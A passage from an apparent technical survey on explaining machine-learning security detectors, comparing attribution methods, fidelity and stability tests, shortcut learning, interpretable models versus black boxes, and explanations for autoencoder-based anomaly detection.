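The three methods that work from altered copies were also unstable. Warnecke and colleagues compared the top 50 instructions from two runs on DAMD. The overlap was 0.04 for LIME, or two instructions, and 0.007 for SHAP, or less than one instruction. LIME and LEMNA used 500 copies per explanation, which is very few for an input with up to half a million features. More copies would probably raise the overlap, but each explanation would take longer.

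Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME for people who see only the detector's scores. The advice was reasonable given their evidence, which has two weak points. The first three methods are perfectly stable because they are deterministic, and a method that highlights the same wrong feature every time would also score 1. The test for Drebin+ and the PDF detector sets features to zero, which is also a common baseline for Integrated Gradients, and this gives an advantage to methods that define a feature's absence the same way as the test.

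### Later comparisons have other winners

Later studies mostly measure fidelity by removing features, singly or in groups, and correlating the drops in the score with the features' attributions. For the workstation, removing A, B and C one at a time lowers the score by 0.60, 0.75 and 0.20, and the correlation of these drops with the Shapley values is above 0.99. Unlike descriptive accuracy, this test uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order.

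Bhusal and colleagues applied eight methods to three tasks: finding anomalies in the logs of a distributed file system, classifying PDF malware and spotting manipulated images. On average, Integrated Gradients had the highest correlation, 0.777, against 0.217 for LIME and 0.171 for SHAP. They conclude that gradient-based methods consistently beat methods that alter the input, but plain gradients had the lowest correlation, 0.105, and occlusion, which replaces features with baseline values and records the change in output, reached 0.676. Occlusion is nearly the same calculation as the test, so its high score is weak evidence that an analyst should prefer it.

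The same researchers also showed explanations to one or two security experts per task. For an anomalous sequence of ten log events, about half the methods gave most weight to a message about receiving a block of data. The expert, who had more than ten years of experience, thought this event should not have been chosen. Another expert would have kept only the methods for the PDF task that put the position of images at the top. These are opinions about what anomalies and malware look like. They can show that an explanation is surprising, but a surprising explanation may accurately describe a detector that has learned something odd.

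Kalakoti and colleagues got a very different ranking on alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology. Their network sorted alerts into important and irrelevant, and classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly. They compared four explanation methods on 2,000 alerts. DeepLIFT had the highest faithfulness correlation, 0.756, followed by LIME at 0.421, SHAP at 0.396 and Integrated Gradients at 0.176. The ranking changed with a second measure of fidelity, monotonicity, which is based on whether the score changes consistently as features are added in order of importance. Integrated Gradients rose from last to second on this measure, with 73.7% compared with DeepLIFT's 78.4%.

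Kalakoti and colleagues also report reliability, which measures how closely an explanation's top features match the five that the university's analysts named as most important. DeepLIFT's top five contained about 68% of them on average, and Integrated Gradients' contained 34%. Agreement with analysts is useful, but it isn't evidence of fidelity. If the network had learned to use an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation would have to list it and would score lower on reliability as a result.

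*False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) compared 20 explanation methods that have full access to the neural network, using a domain-name classifier. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examined explanations of three types of model on four public datasets of network traffic. The table covers Integrated Gradients in these two studies and the three already discussed.

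| Study | What the detector examines | Fidelity test | Best method | Place of Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Apps, PDF files, source code | Score left after removal | Integrated Gradients | 1st of 6 |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Logs, PDF files, images | Correlation | Integrated Gradients | 1st of 8 |
| Drichel and Meyer | Domain names | Score left after deleting characters | Integrated Gradients | 1st of 20 |
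| Drichel and Meyer | Domain names | Score left after replacing characters with padding | B-cos, which modifies the network itself | 7th of 20 |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | Alerts from a real SOC | Correlation | DeepLIFT | 4th of 4 |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Network traffic (neural network only) | Correlation | SHAP | 2nd of 4 |

SHAP was the least faithful method in 2019 but ranks first in the last row, with an average correlation of 0.63. SHAP can refer to different calculations, so part of the change may come from the version used and its background data. The detectors, baselines and tests also differ, and no study has varied them one at a time. Published rankings can therefore help in choosing which methods to include in a trial, but they are a poor substitute for running one.

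### The same alert, a similar alert, a retrained model

An analyst may see explanations change for at least three reasons. A method that involves randomness can explain the same alert differently on repeated runs, two nearly identical alerts can get different explanations, and an alert's explanation can change after the vendor updates the detector. Authors sometimes use "stability" to mean consistency in any of these cases, although a method can be consistent in one and not in another.

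Sampling noise remains a problem in newer comparisons. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), a model that produces its own explanations repeated them perfectly, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA did not. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did find that LIME repeated its top features perfectly in six of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but this depended on the kind of altered copies that LIME sent to the detector. When they made the copies obey the rules of network protocols, the average overlap in those six cases fell to 0.575.

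Kalakoti and colleagues compared each alert's explanation with those of its close neighbours. The largest change averaged 0.0008 for DeepLIFT, 0.177 for Integrated Gradients and 0.362 for LIME, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients gives the same explanation every time for the same alert, but its explanations varied much more than DeepLIFT's across similar alerts.

The type of detector also partly determines how stable its explanations are and how long they take to compute. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, trained tree-based models on traffic from internet-connected household and office devices and explained them with TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise. He changed selected traffic measurements slightly and kept only the changes that left the verdict the same and moved the model's confidence by at most 0.05. A random forest, which averages many trees, had the most stable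 explanations overall. XGBoost, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, detected attacks best, but more of its top features changed. It was also much faster to explain, taking 1.5 seconds for 5,000 explanations, compared with 701 seconds for the random forest. These results come from one dataset and one set of trained models, so they aren't enough to decide which type of model a SOC should buy.

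Drichel and Meyer tested how retraining affects explanations. They trained the same network four times on different parts of the data and measured how much each character's relevance varied between the four versions. Deep Taylor, which passes relevance back through the layers much as LRP does, varied least, with an average standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.18 for Integrated Gradients and 0.28 for plain gradients. Some variation may be legitimate, because the retrained networks may have learned different features, but it is still confusing for an analyst when the explanation for familiar malware changes.

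### Problems with removing features

A removal test treats a fall in the detector's score as a sign of lost information, but the score may also fall because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Drichel and Meyer had to choose between two imperfect ways of removing a character from a domain name. Deleting it changes the name's length, which the classifier also uses. Replacing it with the padding symbol keeps the length but puts padding in the middle of the name, which never occurred in training. This choice alone moved Integrated Gradients from first to seventh place.

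The altered input may also be impossible, as some counterfactuals are. El-Mahmoud and colleagues list rules that every traffic record must satisfy. For example, fields that exist only in TCP must be zero for other protocols. Setting features to zero or to their averages one by one can easily break such rules.

Two detectors can give the same score to every possible connection and differ only on impossible ones. They would raise the same alerts in a SOC, but an explanation method that queries them with impossible connections can return different reasons for those alerts. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the method gets all its information from inputs that satisfy the rules for possible connections and makes the same random choices for both detectors. The proof also covers tests of the explanations, since a removal test sends altered inputs to the detector too.

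El-Mahmoud and colleagues' remedy is to replace features with realistic values. For LIME, they draw values from real traffic, alter the continuous measurements, and then repair any record that breaks a rule. This reversed the sign of the fidelity correlation in five of 12 cases. For neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, so the features it ranked higher tended to matter slightly less. Taken at face value, the realistic version of LIME explains the detector worse. But the fidelity test still replaced features with their averages, and the researchers have not measured how often that broke the rules. The test may favour explanations built from similarly unrealistic inputs. Because the new version changes LIME's sampling as well as adding repairs, the effect of the rules alone is unknown. The paper does not report the data splits or random seeds, so the experiment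 cannot be rerun exactly.

Another remedy is ROAR, a method El-Mahmoud and colleagues mention among earlier tests, which removes the features and then retrains the model so that inputs without them resemble its training data. The new model may use a substitute for the missing feature and perform just as well, even though the old model relied on that feature. Retraining is therefore good evidence about whether a detector could do without a feature, as in the botnet example, but weaker evidence about why the deployed detector raised a particular alert.

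Substitute features can also make removal tests misleading when the model isn't retrained. The PDF detector has two features that both count JavaScript elements. If either one is enough for a high score, removing the first will change the score little, and an explanation that correctly names only that feature will do badly on the test. Removing both would show their importance.

A keep-only test catches the opposite error, an explanation that leaves out something the detector needed. *PROVEX* (2025), a detector that works on graphs of how programs and files interact, uses both tests. Removing the part of the graph named in the explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.82, and keeping only that part left the probability within 0.15 of the original. In the workstation example, an explanation that names only B does well on the removal test, where the score drops by 0.75, but poorly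 on the keep-only test, where B alone scores 0.20 compared with the original 0.90. Removing both A and B lowers the score by 0.85, and keeping only those two gives 0.70. The pair is therefore the better explanation, but 0.70 is still below the alert threshold, so C also contributed to the alert.

Comparing several methods doesn't remove the need for such tests. For VulDeePecker, all six methods in the 2019 study chose different top-ten features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of model-explainer combinations on each dataset, and the top five features overlapped by only 17% to 32% on average. For one neural network, the LIME and SHAP rankings were slightly negatively correlated (−0.14). The methods are therefore not interchangeable, although two different lists may both be partly right if several features carry the same information.

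### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Faithful explanations are most clearly useful to the people who build detectors. A detector can reach high accuracy through a shortcut, as the botnet classifier did, by relying on a pattern in the training data that has little to do with attacks. Measuring accuracy on test data from the same source won't reveal the shortcut, because the pattern holds there too.

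Warnecke and colleagues report such artifacts in all four of their security tasks but describe them in detail for only three. The PDF detector used the number of boxes in US letter size. Drebin+ recognised harmless apps partly by the combination of touchscreen support, a launcher entry and internet permission, all of which are also common in malware. For VulDeePecker, the explanations gave high relevance to many semicolons, brackets and equals signs. The system also cut code off after 50 tokens, which removed important parts. The explanations for DAMD, however, supported the detector, because the instructions they highlighted in GoldDream belong to the function that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

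Drichel and Meyer measured how much damage the shortcuts could do in classifiers that detect algorithmically generated domain names. Malware uses domain generation algorithms to produce many domain names, then tries them until it reaches one that its operator has registered. Defenders train classifiers to recognise the generated names. The network that Drichel and Meyer examined had an accuracy of 99.86%, detected 99.98% of generated names and wrongly flagged 0.26% of harmless ones.

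They computed the relevance of each character with five methods, grouped similar explanations automatically and read through the groups by hand. This suggested five biases, which they then checked by experiment or in the training data:

- Long names looked harmless. The longest generated name in the training data had 59 characters.
- Names with many dots looked harmless. Harmless names had about seven dots on average, and generated ones had about one.
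- Names beginning with "www." looked harmless.
- The ending of the name, such as ".com" or ".tech", had a strong influence, and endings absent from training tended to look harmless.
- Some harmless training names were invalid or specific to the university where the researchers had recorded them, which made them easy to classify.

Drichel and Meyer tested the third bias, which the explanations had led them to suspect, by putting "www." in front of 585,907 generated names that the classifiers had caught. The classifiers then accepted 434,916 (74%) of them as harmless. This was evidence of the bias, and unlike most removal tests, the experiment used inputs that an attacker could really produce.

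In the test of name endings, Drichel and Meyer left all names generated by the malware Mirai out of the training data. The classifiers still caught the Mirai names ending in ".online" and ".tech" but missed every one ending in ".support". They caught ".tech" by luck, because it ends in "ch", the country code of Switzerland, which was much more common among the malicious training names than among the harmless ones.

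Removing the shortcuts made the classifier less accurate. When it was given only the part of the name that an operator registers, without the ending or any prefixes, detection fell to 88.8% and false positives rose to 10.5%. In a stricter trial, Drichel and Meyer trained such a classifier on data from a university in 2017 and tested it on a company's traffic from about 17 months later. It caught 85.7% of the generated names on average and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the 311 million harmless ones, or roughly 1.6 million names. They therefore propose running the restricted classifier next to the original one. If only the restricted one flags a name, an attacker may be exploiting a shortcut.

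A global surrogate can also reveal shortcuts. Jacobs and colleagues (2022) built TRUSTEE, a tool that extracts decision trees from learned models of network traffic. An engineer can read such a tree from the top, and if the first split is on the source port, as it might have been for the botnet classifier, the engineer knows to check whether the model is using that feature as a shortcut.

The tree is informative only to the extent that it agrees with the original model. In *UNAD+* (2026), a system for detecting unknown network attacks, a decision tree gave the same answer as a random forest more than 99% of the time on two datasets. Agreement on flagged inputs alone is a more informative measure, because if a detector flags 1% of its inputs, a tree that always answers "harmless" still agrees with it 99% of the time. A tree that agrees on the flagged inputs may still use different features,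 so an engineer should confirm a suspected shortcut on the original model, as Drichel and Meyer did with "www.".

### Checking an explainer before deployment

A SOC or vendor can check an explanation method with a few hundred of its own past alerts, including some false positives, and some attacks the detector missed. Whoever runs the check should decide in advance what result would be good enough.

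1. Write down the versions of the detector and the explanation method, the baseline or background data, and the number of altered copies. Changing any of these can change the explanations.
2. Start with a detector whose reasons are known, such as a written rule that requires A, B and C. If the method gives weight to features outside the rule, something is wrong with the method or its settings.
3. Explain every sample and count the empty or failed results, separately for flagged and unflagged samples. Record the slowest times as well as the average.
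4. Run the method several times on each sample and compare the top features. Then make small, realistic changes that leave the verdict the same, and compare again. If the lists vary, increase the number of copies or show analysts only the features that keep coming back.
5. Remove the top features and record the drop in the score, then keep only those features and record what remains. Use at least two kinds of replacement that respect the file format or protocol, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen features. If random features do nearly as well, the ranking is of little use.
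6. If the parameters are accessible, replace them with random numbers and explain the same samples again. Bhusal and colleagues note that some methods return much the same attributions even then, so those attributions can't be describing what the detector learned.
7. Pick the features that look least related to attacks and change them in real samples, as in the "www." experiment. A large change in the verdict points to a fault in the detector, and the engineers should deal with it before analysts see any explanations.
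8. Repeat the check after every update of the detector, and tell analysts if the usual explanation for a familiar kind of alert has changed.

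## Can a detector be readable by design without losing accuracy?

Post-hoc explanations need checking because the explanation and the detector are separate calculations. If people can read the detector itself, there is only one calculation to check. Whether a readable detector misses more attacks or raises more false alarms depends on the input features, how quickly malware changes and how good the best unreadable alternative is.

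The workstation example shows that a detector can be readable without losing accuracy. Its detector raises an alert only when A, B and C are all present. A points sheet that gives one point for each and alerts at three points gives the same result on all eight possible inputs. However, the sheet doesn't reproduce the detector's scores. The detector gives A and B together 0.70 and B and C together 0.30, while the sheet gives both pairs two points. An engineer who lowered the detector's threshold to 0.50 would need a new sheet, because the detector would then alert on A and B but not on B and C.

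### How readable models reach a verdict

A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, built the best-known security example, the linear predecessor of the Drebin+ network. Drebin reads an Android app without running it and collects features such as permissions, suspicious function calls and network addresses. The dataset contained about 545,000 different features, but only those present in an app count towards its score:

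f(x) = Σ wₛ, summed over the features s in app x

Drebin flags an app if its score f(x) exceeds a threshold. It then selects the features that pushed the app most strongly towards "malicious" and inserts them into ready-made sentences, such as "Communication with host" followed by the address. For the GoldDream family, the top features were a call that sends text messages (average weight 1.07), the address of an outside server (0.93) and permission to delete packages (0.58). These numbers are the model's own weights, so no separate method has to estimate how much each feature contributed. The list is incomplete because it leaves out the features that counted in the app's favour.

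A small decision tree applies a series of tests, and the path through them explains the verdict. In the botnet experiment by Nadeem and colleagues, a small tree nearly matched the larger classifier at first. It fell 16 percentage points behind when the researchers removed the two shortcut features, which had hidden most of the accuracy lost by using a readable model.

A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements in which the first match decides. For the workstation, it could be "if A and B and C, alert; otherwise, don't". Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, extracted similar but unordered rules for EMBER, a public dataset with 800,000 labelled Windows programs. Their neural network takes yes/no features, and they explain each verdict by joining the most relevant features with "and". They then join the most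 useful explanations with "or" to get a rule for all malware. To limit false positives, they select explanations by precision, the share of flagged files that are really malicious. They report accuracy on a par with black-box models. The rule is not the network's actual computation, so they also measure how often the two agree.

A generalized additive model replaces the fixed weights with curves:

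g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability, g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. If the workstation detector used the number of other machines that had contacted the server, the curve for that feature might add 1.5 for no other machines and subtract 1 for a hundred. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) says that plots of these curves describe the model exactly. The Explainable Boosting Machine, introduced in *InterpretML* (2019), learns the curves from small trees, training on one feature at a time. It can also add terms for pairs of features, which would capture the joint effect of A and B. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) applies this model to network traffic alongside less readable tree-based models.

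A prototype model classifies an input by its similarity to learned examples of each class. XSEC, a 2026 version for security, shows how much of such a model a person can read.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should use readable models for such decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She writes that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm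 did.

Her explanation for this is the "Rashomon set", the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best. Finite data often allow many different models to perform almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This makes a good readable model plausible, but someone still has to find it, and the search can be computationally hard. Rudin describes it as minimising

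share of training samples misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, the optimisation includes a further condition only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. That threshold is far too coarse for a SOC. If nearly all the files are benign, a condition that prevented 5,000 false alerts per million files would reduce the error by only half a percentage point, so the optimisation would leave it out.

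Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful, since a perfect copy of the model would make the original unnecessary. This is a strong objection to surrogate models but a weaker one to limited statements about a black box. For example, "Without regular timing, the score falls to 0.15" is exactly true of the workstation detector, even though it doesn't describe the whole model.

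Her most useful point for triage is that a points sheet lets an analyst take account of information from outside the data. Suppose the analyst learns that IT installed the new program yesterday. The analyst can discount the point for C and see that only two remain. If the detector gave only an unexplained score of 0.90, there would be no obvious way to work out how much the news should lower it.

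### Unreadable features, large models and raw code

Rudin's claim about accuracy depends on meaningful features, which many malware detectors lack. *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis* (2020) trains a logistic regression, among other models, on short runs of hexadecimal code. Logistic regression is a linear model, so an analyst can look up the weight of any run. But the analyst would still have to find the run in the program and examine the surrounding instructions to learn what it does.

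Size is another obstacle. Rudin herself notes that common methods of building trees may use 200 conditions where five would do. The practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues also found some handwritten rules hard to read. Drebin avoids part of this problem because each app contains only a small share of the features. Nobody can read all 545,000 weights, but an engineer can search them. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) traces most of a Drebin classifier's decline to roughly 100 features. Some of these had counted as evidence that an app was benign but were becoming more common in malware.

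Deep networks can also learn from raw code without anyone choosing the features first, but this doesn't always improve detection. DexRay turns an Android app's bytecode into a greyscale image and classifies it with a neural network. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) collects results in which DexRay and Drebin both had an accuracy of 97%, and DexRay found 95% of the malware compared with Drebin's 94%.

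Some systems add a readable layer to a deep network. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) classifies Windows programs with a neural network that reads sequences of calls to the operating system. Separate rules sort the calls into malicious capabilities. The system was 95.35% accurate on more than 190,000 files, and its list of capabilities could help an analyst decide what to investigate. But the rules don't produce the verdict, so the network may have flagged the program for a reason that isn't on the list.

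### XSEC: masks, prototypes and similarity scores

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* presents XSEC, a model designed to make explanation part of the prediction. XSEC makes each prediction in four steps.

1. A set of learned masks selects groups of features. A mask has a value near 1 for each feature it keeps and near 0 for each one it drops. Training favours masks that keep few features and differ from one another.
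2. A neural network, the encoder, turns each group into a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. XSEC compares each embedding with its own prototype, a typical embedding for one class. With d as the distance between them and ε as a small constant, the similarity is s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). If ε is 0.01, a perfect match scores 4.6, and a distance of 1 scores 0.68.
4. A final layer weights the similarities and converts them into class probabilities.

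The main experiments used ten prototypes per class. For the explanation, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, each multiplied by its similarity score:

w = Σ sᵢmᵢ

If one malicious prototype covers features A and B with a similarity of 2.0, and another covers B and C with a similarity of 0.5, the explanation scores A at 2.0, B at 2.5 and C at 0.5. Each prototype gives every feature in its mask the same credit, however the encoder used it. The calculation also leaves out the final layer's weights and the prototypes of other classes. XSEC is more readable than an ordinary neural network, but a person still can't follow its whole computation.

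The masks don't change after training, so every file or connection goes through the same feature groups, and only the similarity scores vary. For a given trained model, XSEC's explanations are deterministic, like those of six other methods in the comparison. They could change after retraining, which can produce new masks and prototypes.

XSEC's average accuracy over five tasks was 97.33%. The ordinary neural networks in the table averaged 98.20%:

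| Task | XSEC accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy | XSEC false positives | Ordinary network false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 0.70% | 0.10% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.10% | 7.10% | 3.80% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.42% | 1.10% | 0.95% |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 95.72% | 1.32% | 1.09% |
| Network attack types | 99.92% | 99.92% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

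A convolutional network and ProtoPNet, an older prototype model, were more accurate than XSEC on all five tasks, and a transformer was more accurate on two. XSEC's explanations did well in tests that kept the top features, but occlusion did best when the researchers scrambled those features. Some competing methods also gave sparser explanations, and two gradient-based methods were faster on most tasks.

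With 20 prototypes per class instead of ten, XSEC's accuracy on PDF malware rose to 99.70% and its false positives fell to zero, but the fidelity of its explanations declined slightly. XSEC was not compared with a linear model, a decision tree, an additive model or boosted trees. The tasks have between 38 and 135 features, many of them meaningful. Rudin would expect simple models to do well on such data, so a much simpler detector might match XSEC.

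XSEC's explanations also made it easier to find a likely shortcut, though they didn't prevent the model from learning it. Most benign connections in the intrusion data had a minimum "time to live" of 31, a value that depends on network routes and computer settings. Malicious ones often had higher values. XSEC relied on this feature when it correctly flagged an attack with a value of 254, and again when it wrongly flagged a harmless connection with the same value.

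### What a small loss of accuracy costs

Average accuracy is a poor way to judge this trade-off. On a test set that is half malicious, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. In a company that scans a million benign files a day, the same increase raises the number of false alerts from 1,000 to 2,000. If the readable detector causes that increase, analysts must clear each false alert in half the time to keep their workload the same.

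At the rates in the table, XSEC would raise 7,000 false alerts per million benign PDF files, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary network. These projections are very uncertain because the test set contained only about 1,000 benign PDFs, of which XSEC misclassified seven and the ordinary network one. Even zero false positives in 1,000 files would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%.

A fair comparison would set each detector's threshold to produce the same low false-positive rate, then count how much malware each one catches. The XSEC results use each model's default decision. In its original evaluation, Drebin detected 94% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. Arp and colleagues thought this acceptable for phones, since the average US user had 41 apps in 2012. At that rate, a company scanning a million benign files would get 10,000 false alerts. Saxe (2015) reported 95% detection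 at a 0.1% false-positive rate in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*. That network was tested on Windows programs, so the two results don't show whether it was better than a linear model.

### Comparisons at similar false-positive rates

Liu and colleagues' results come closer to a fair test. They cover two sets of Android apps in time order, with about 10% malware, and the models receive newly labelled apps every month. The researchers did not fix the false-positive rates in advance, but some of the average rates nearly match. The table shows results with 50 new labels a month for the older apps and 200 for the newer ones. At these settings, the linear model has similar false-positive rates to Enc+MLP, a specialised network that learns to place related malware close together before classifying it.

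| Model | 2012–2018: missed malware | 2012–2018: false positives | 2019–2021: missed malware | 2019–2021: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 16.92% | 0.61% | 40.31% | 0.37% |
| Plain neural network | 23.77% | 0.52% | 42.57% | 0.34% |
| Specialised neural network | 15.15% | 0.64% | 27.67% | 0.39% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 14.70% | 0.33% | 22.19% | 0.13% |

The linear model missed less malware than the plain neural network in both periods, with slightly more false positives. It missed about two percentage points more of the older malware than the specialised network did, and almost 13 points more of the newer malware. CatBoost did better still, with fewer false positives. Liu and colleagues count it as a traditional model, but they ran it for 1,000 rounds with trees up to ten levels deep, so it isn't readable. The specialised network also differed from the other models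 in how new apps were chosen for labelling, which may account for part of its lead.

Liu and colleagues' linear model did much better when it was not tested over time. On the dataset used for DexRay, its accuracy was 96%, compared with 97% for DetectBERT, a detector based on a language model. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) says that Drebin performs as well as the state of the art if its operators retrain it as malware changes. In the 2019–2021 results, however, monthly updates did not close the gap.

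Richer program data may help detectors when malware changes. Liu and colleagues also tested a network whose input is a graph of the order in which an app's instructions can run. It performed about as well as a random forest until mid-2019 and better on most later batches. The network took 20 hours to train, compared with 89 seconds for the forest. Since a random forest isn't readable either, this result is stronger evidence for richer program data than against readable models.

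Published studies suggest that readable detectors lose little accuracy compared with ordinary neural networks when the features are meaningful and new samples resemble the training data. When malware changes, they can detect much less of it than a specialised network or a large set of boosted trees. Most of the evidence concerns linear models for Android, and none of these studies tests an additive model or an optimised rule list against the best black box at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are. A SOC could ask its vendor to compare the two kinds of detector on files newer than the training data, with both set to produce the number of false alerts its analysts can handle.

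## How can an alert from an unsupervised anomaly detector be explained?

An unsupervised anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity, so an explanation of its alert cannot cite malicious samples from its training. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, argue that the explanation should instead show why the detector did not accept the event as normal. This requires a normal event for comparison, and the reason given depends on which normal event is used.

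Suppose the accounts workstation's new backup program uploads several gigabytes one night. That is unusual for this workstation, but routine for a file server and typical of every other machine that received the program that day. The detector's training data determine which comparison it makes, often without anyone having chosen it. Normal activity also comes in several kinds. *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a server that handles web pages, email and a database. The traffic for these three services differs so much that no single description fits all of it. The paper defines detection as flagging any event whose estimated probability under normal conditions is below a threshold. Since the threshold is above zero, some rare but harmless events will always fall below it.

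### Reconstruction error can point to the wrong feature

Many anomaly detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress an event's features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the features from those numbers. Training on ordinary events makes the rebuilt values match the originals closely. Unfamiliar events come out worse, so the detector uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score:

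L = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Here xᵢ is the actual value of feature i and xᵢ′ is the rebuilt value. The table shows one hour of the workstation's traffic, with each feature scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Feature | Actual | Rebuilt | Squared error | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 61% |
| Data received | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Servers contacted | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 1% |

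The simplest explanation lists the features by their share of the reconstruction error, but a normal feature can have a large share. Suppose that in ordinary hours the data received equals 0.8 times the data sent, minus 0.12, and that an autoencoder rebuilds each of the two from the other. A typical hour has 0.4 sent and 0.2 received. A thief then copies files out of the company, and the data sent jumps to 0.9. The autoencoder calculates from this value that 0.6 should have been received. The actual figure is still 0.2, so the data received gets 39% of the squared error. An analyst who reads the list would probably conclude that something is wrong with the data received, although only the data sent has changed.

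The same numbers also fit a different event. The workstation might normally send 0.9 and receive 0.6 at this hour, until a faulty server cuts the data received to 0.2. The input, rebuilt values and errors would be identical, but the feature with the largest error, data sent, would be normal. The errors show that the usual relation between the two features has broken down, but not which feature changed. To find out, the analyst needs to know how much the workstation normally sends at that hour.

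### SHAP applied to the errors

One remedy is to treat the autoencoder's total reconstruction error as the score and use SHAP to divide it among the features. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model for computer network anomaly detection* (2021) does this for network traffic. One attack had an error of 0.73 against a base value of 0.025, so SHAP divided the difference of 0.705 among the features. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, tried the same approach and found that the top features were mostly those with the largest errors, so it adds little to a simple list of features ranked by error.

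Their preferred method selects the features with the largest rebuilding errors and, for each one, uses KernelSHAP to calculate how the other features influenced its rebuilt value. Features that pushed the rebuilt value away from the actual one count as contributing to the anomaly, and those that pushed it closer count as offsetting it. The analyst sees both groups next to the feature they affected.

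For the workstation, the result depends on the background examples that SHAP uses as its baseline. If they are hours with 0.4 sent and 0.2 received, the rebuilt value for data received has a baseline of 0.2. The large amount of data sent raises that value to 0.6, so SHAP correctly attributes this error to the data sent. If the background examples are hours with 0.9 sent and 0.6 received, SHAP finds no such influence and instead attributes the error in the data sent to the low amount received. SHAP can therefore correct the misplaced blame only if someone has chosen suitable examples of normal activity. Antwarg and colleagues used 200 records with no selection criteria and describe the choice as an open problem.

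They also tested the method on artificial anomalies, whose causes they knew. They generated a million records with six features, in which X₅ = X₁ + X₂ and X₆ = X₃ + X₄, and then replaced X₅ or X₆ with a random value in 5,000 records. They built several autoencoders by hand, each using a different form of the same equation. The table shows the results when only X₅ was altered.

| Equation in the autoencoder | Feature with the large error | Features that SHAP added |
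|---|---|---|
| X₅ = X₁ + X₂ | X₅ | X₁, X₂ |
| X₂ = X₅ − X₁ | X₂ | X₅, X₁ |
| X₁ = X₅ − X₂ | X₁ | X₅, X₂ |

In two of the three autoencoders, the large error was in an unaltered feature. With SHAP, the explanation included all three related features for all but seven of the 5,000 anomalies, and a larger background set fixed those seven. In a second test, the researchers altered 15,000 records with 22 yes/no features and let the autoencoder learn its own weights. Every explanation again included the expected features. The method did well at finding broken relations, but these tests don't show that it can identify the altered feature, because the expected answer also included the unaltered features related to it.

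The results on real records are weaker. Antwarg and colleagues took 400 anomalies from each dataset, replaced the features in the explanation and measured how far the anomaly score fell. On credit-card transactions, replacing the features in the SHAP explanation with their average values lowered the mean error by 31%, compared with 28% for random features. On simulated network attacks, using average values raised the error from 0.0005 to 0.0006. Using the autoencoder's rebuilt values instead lowered it to 0.0003, compared with 0.0004 for random features.

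The researchers also gave a car manufacturer's experts explanations for 114 unusual warranty claims and interviewed four of the experts afterwards. The experts were satisfied with the explanations, and in over 85% of the claims the first one to three features explained the anomaly. The study had no comparison group, and warranty claims don't involve an attacker who tries to look normal.

### The nearest event that would have passed

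DeepAID compares the anomaly with a single reference that the detector accepts as normal. It searches for the reference x* that minimises

‖x* − x‖₂ + λ‖x* − x‖₀, subject to L(x*) < t and 0 ≤ x* ≤ 1

The first term is the distance from the flagged event x. The second is the number of changed features, weighted by λ, and t is the alert threshold. The search follows gradients, so it needs access to the network. After each step, it keeps the changes that matter most and restores the other features to their original values. The explanation is the remaining difference between x and x*, which is why Bhusal and colleagues classify DeepAID as a counterfactual method.

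Suppose the workstation detector's threshold is 0.02 and the search may change one feature. Lowering the data sent from 0.9 to 0.50 brings the error down to 0.019, and so does raising the data received from 0.2 to 0.52. The second change is smaller, so DeepAID would report that the workstation received too little data. If a thief had copied files out, this explanation would describe the detector correctly but give the analyst a poor lead. The reference may also describe impossible traffic, because the search's only constraint is that each feature stays within its range.

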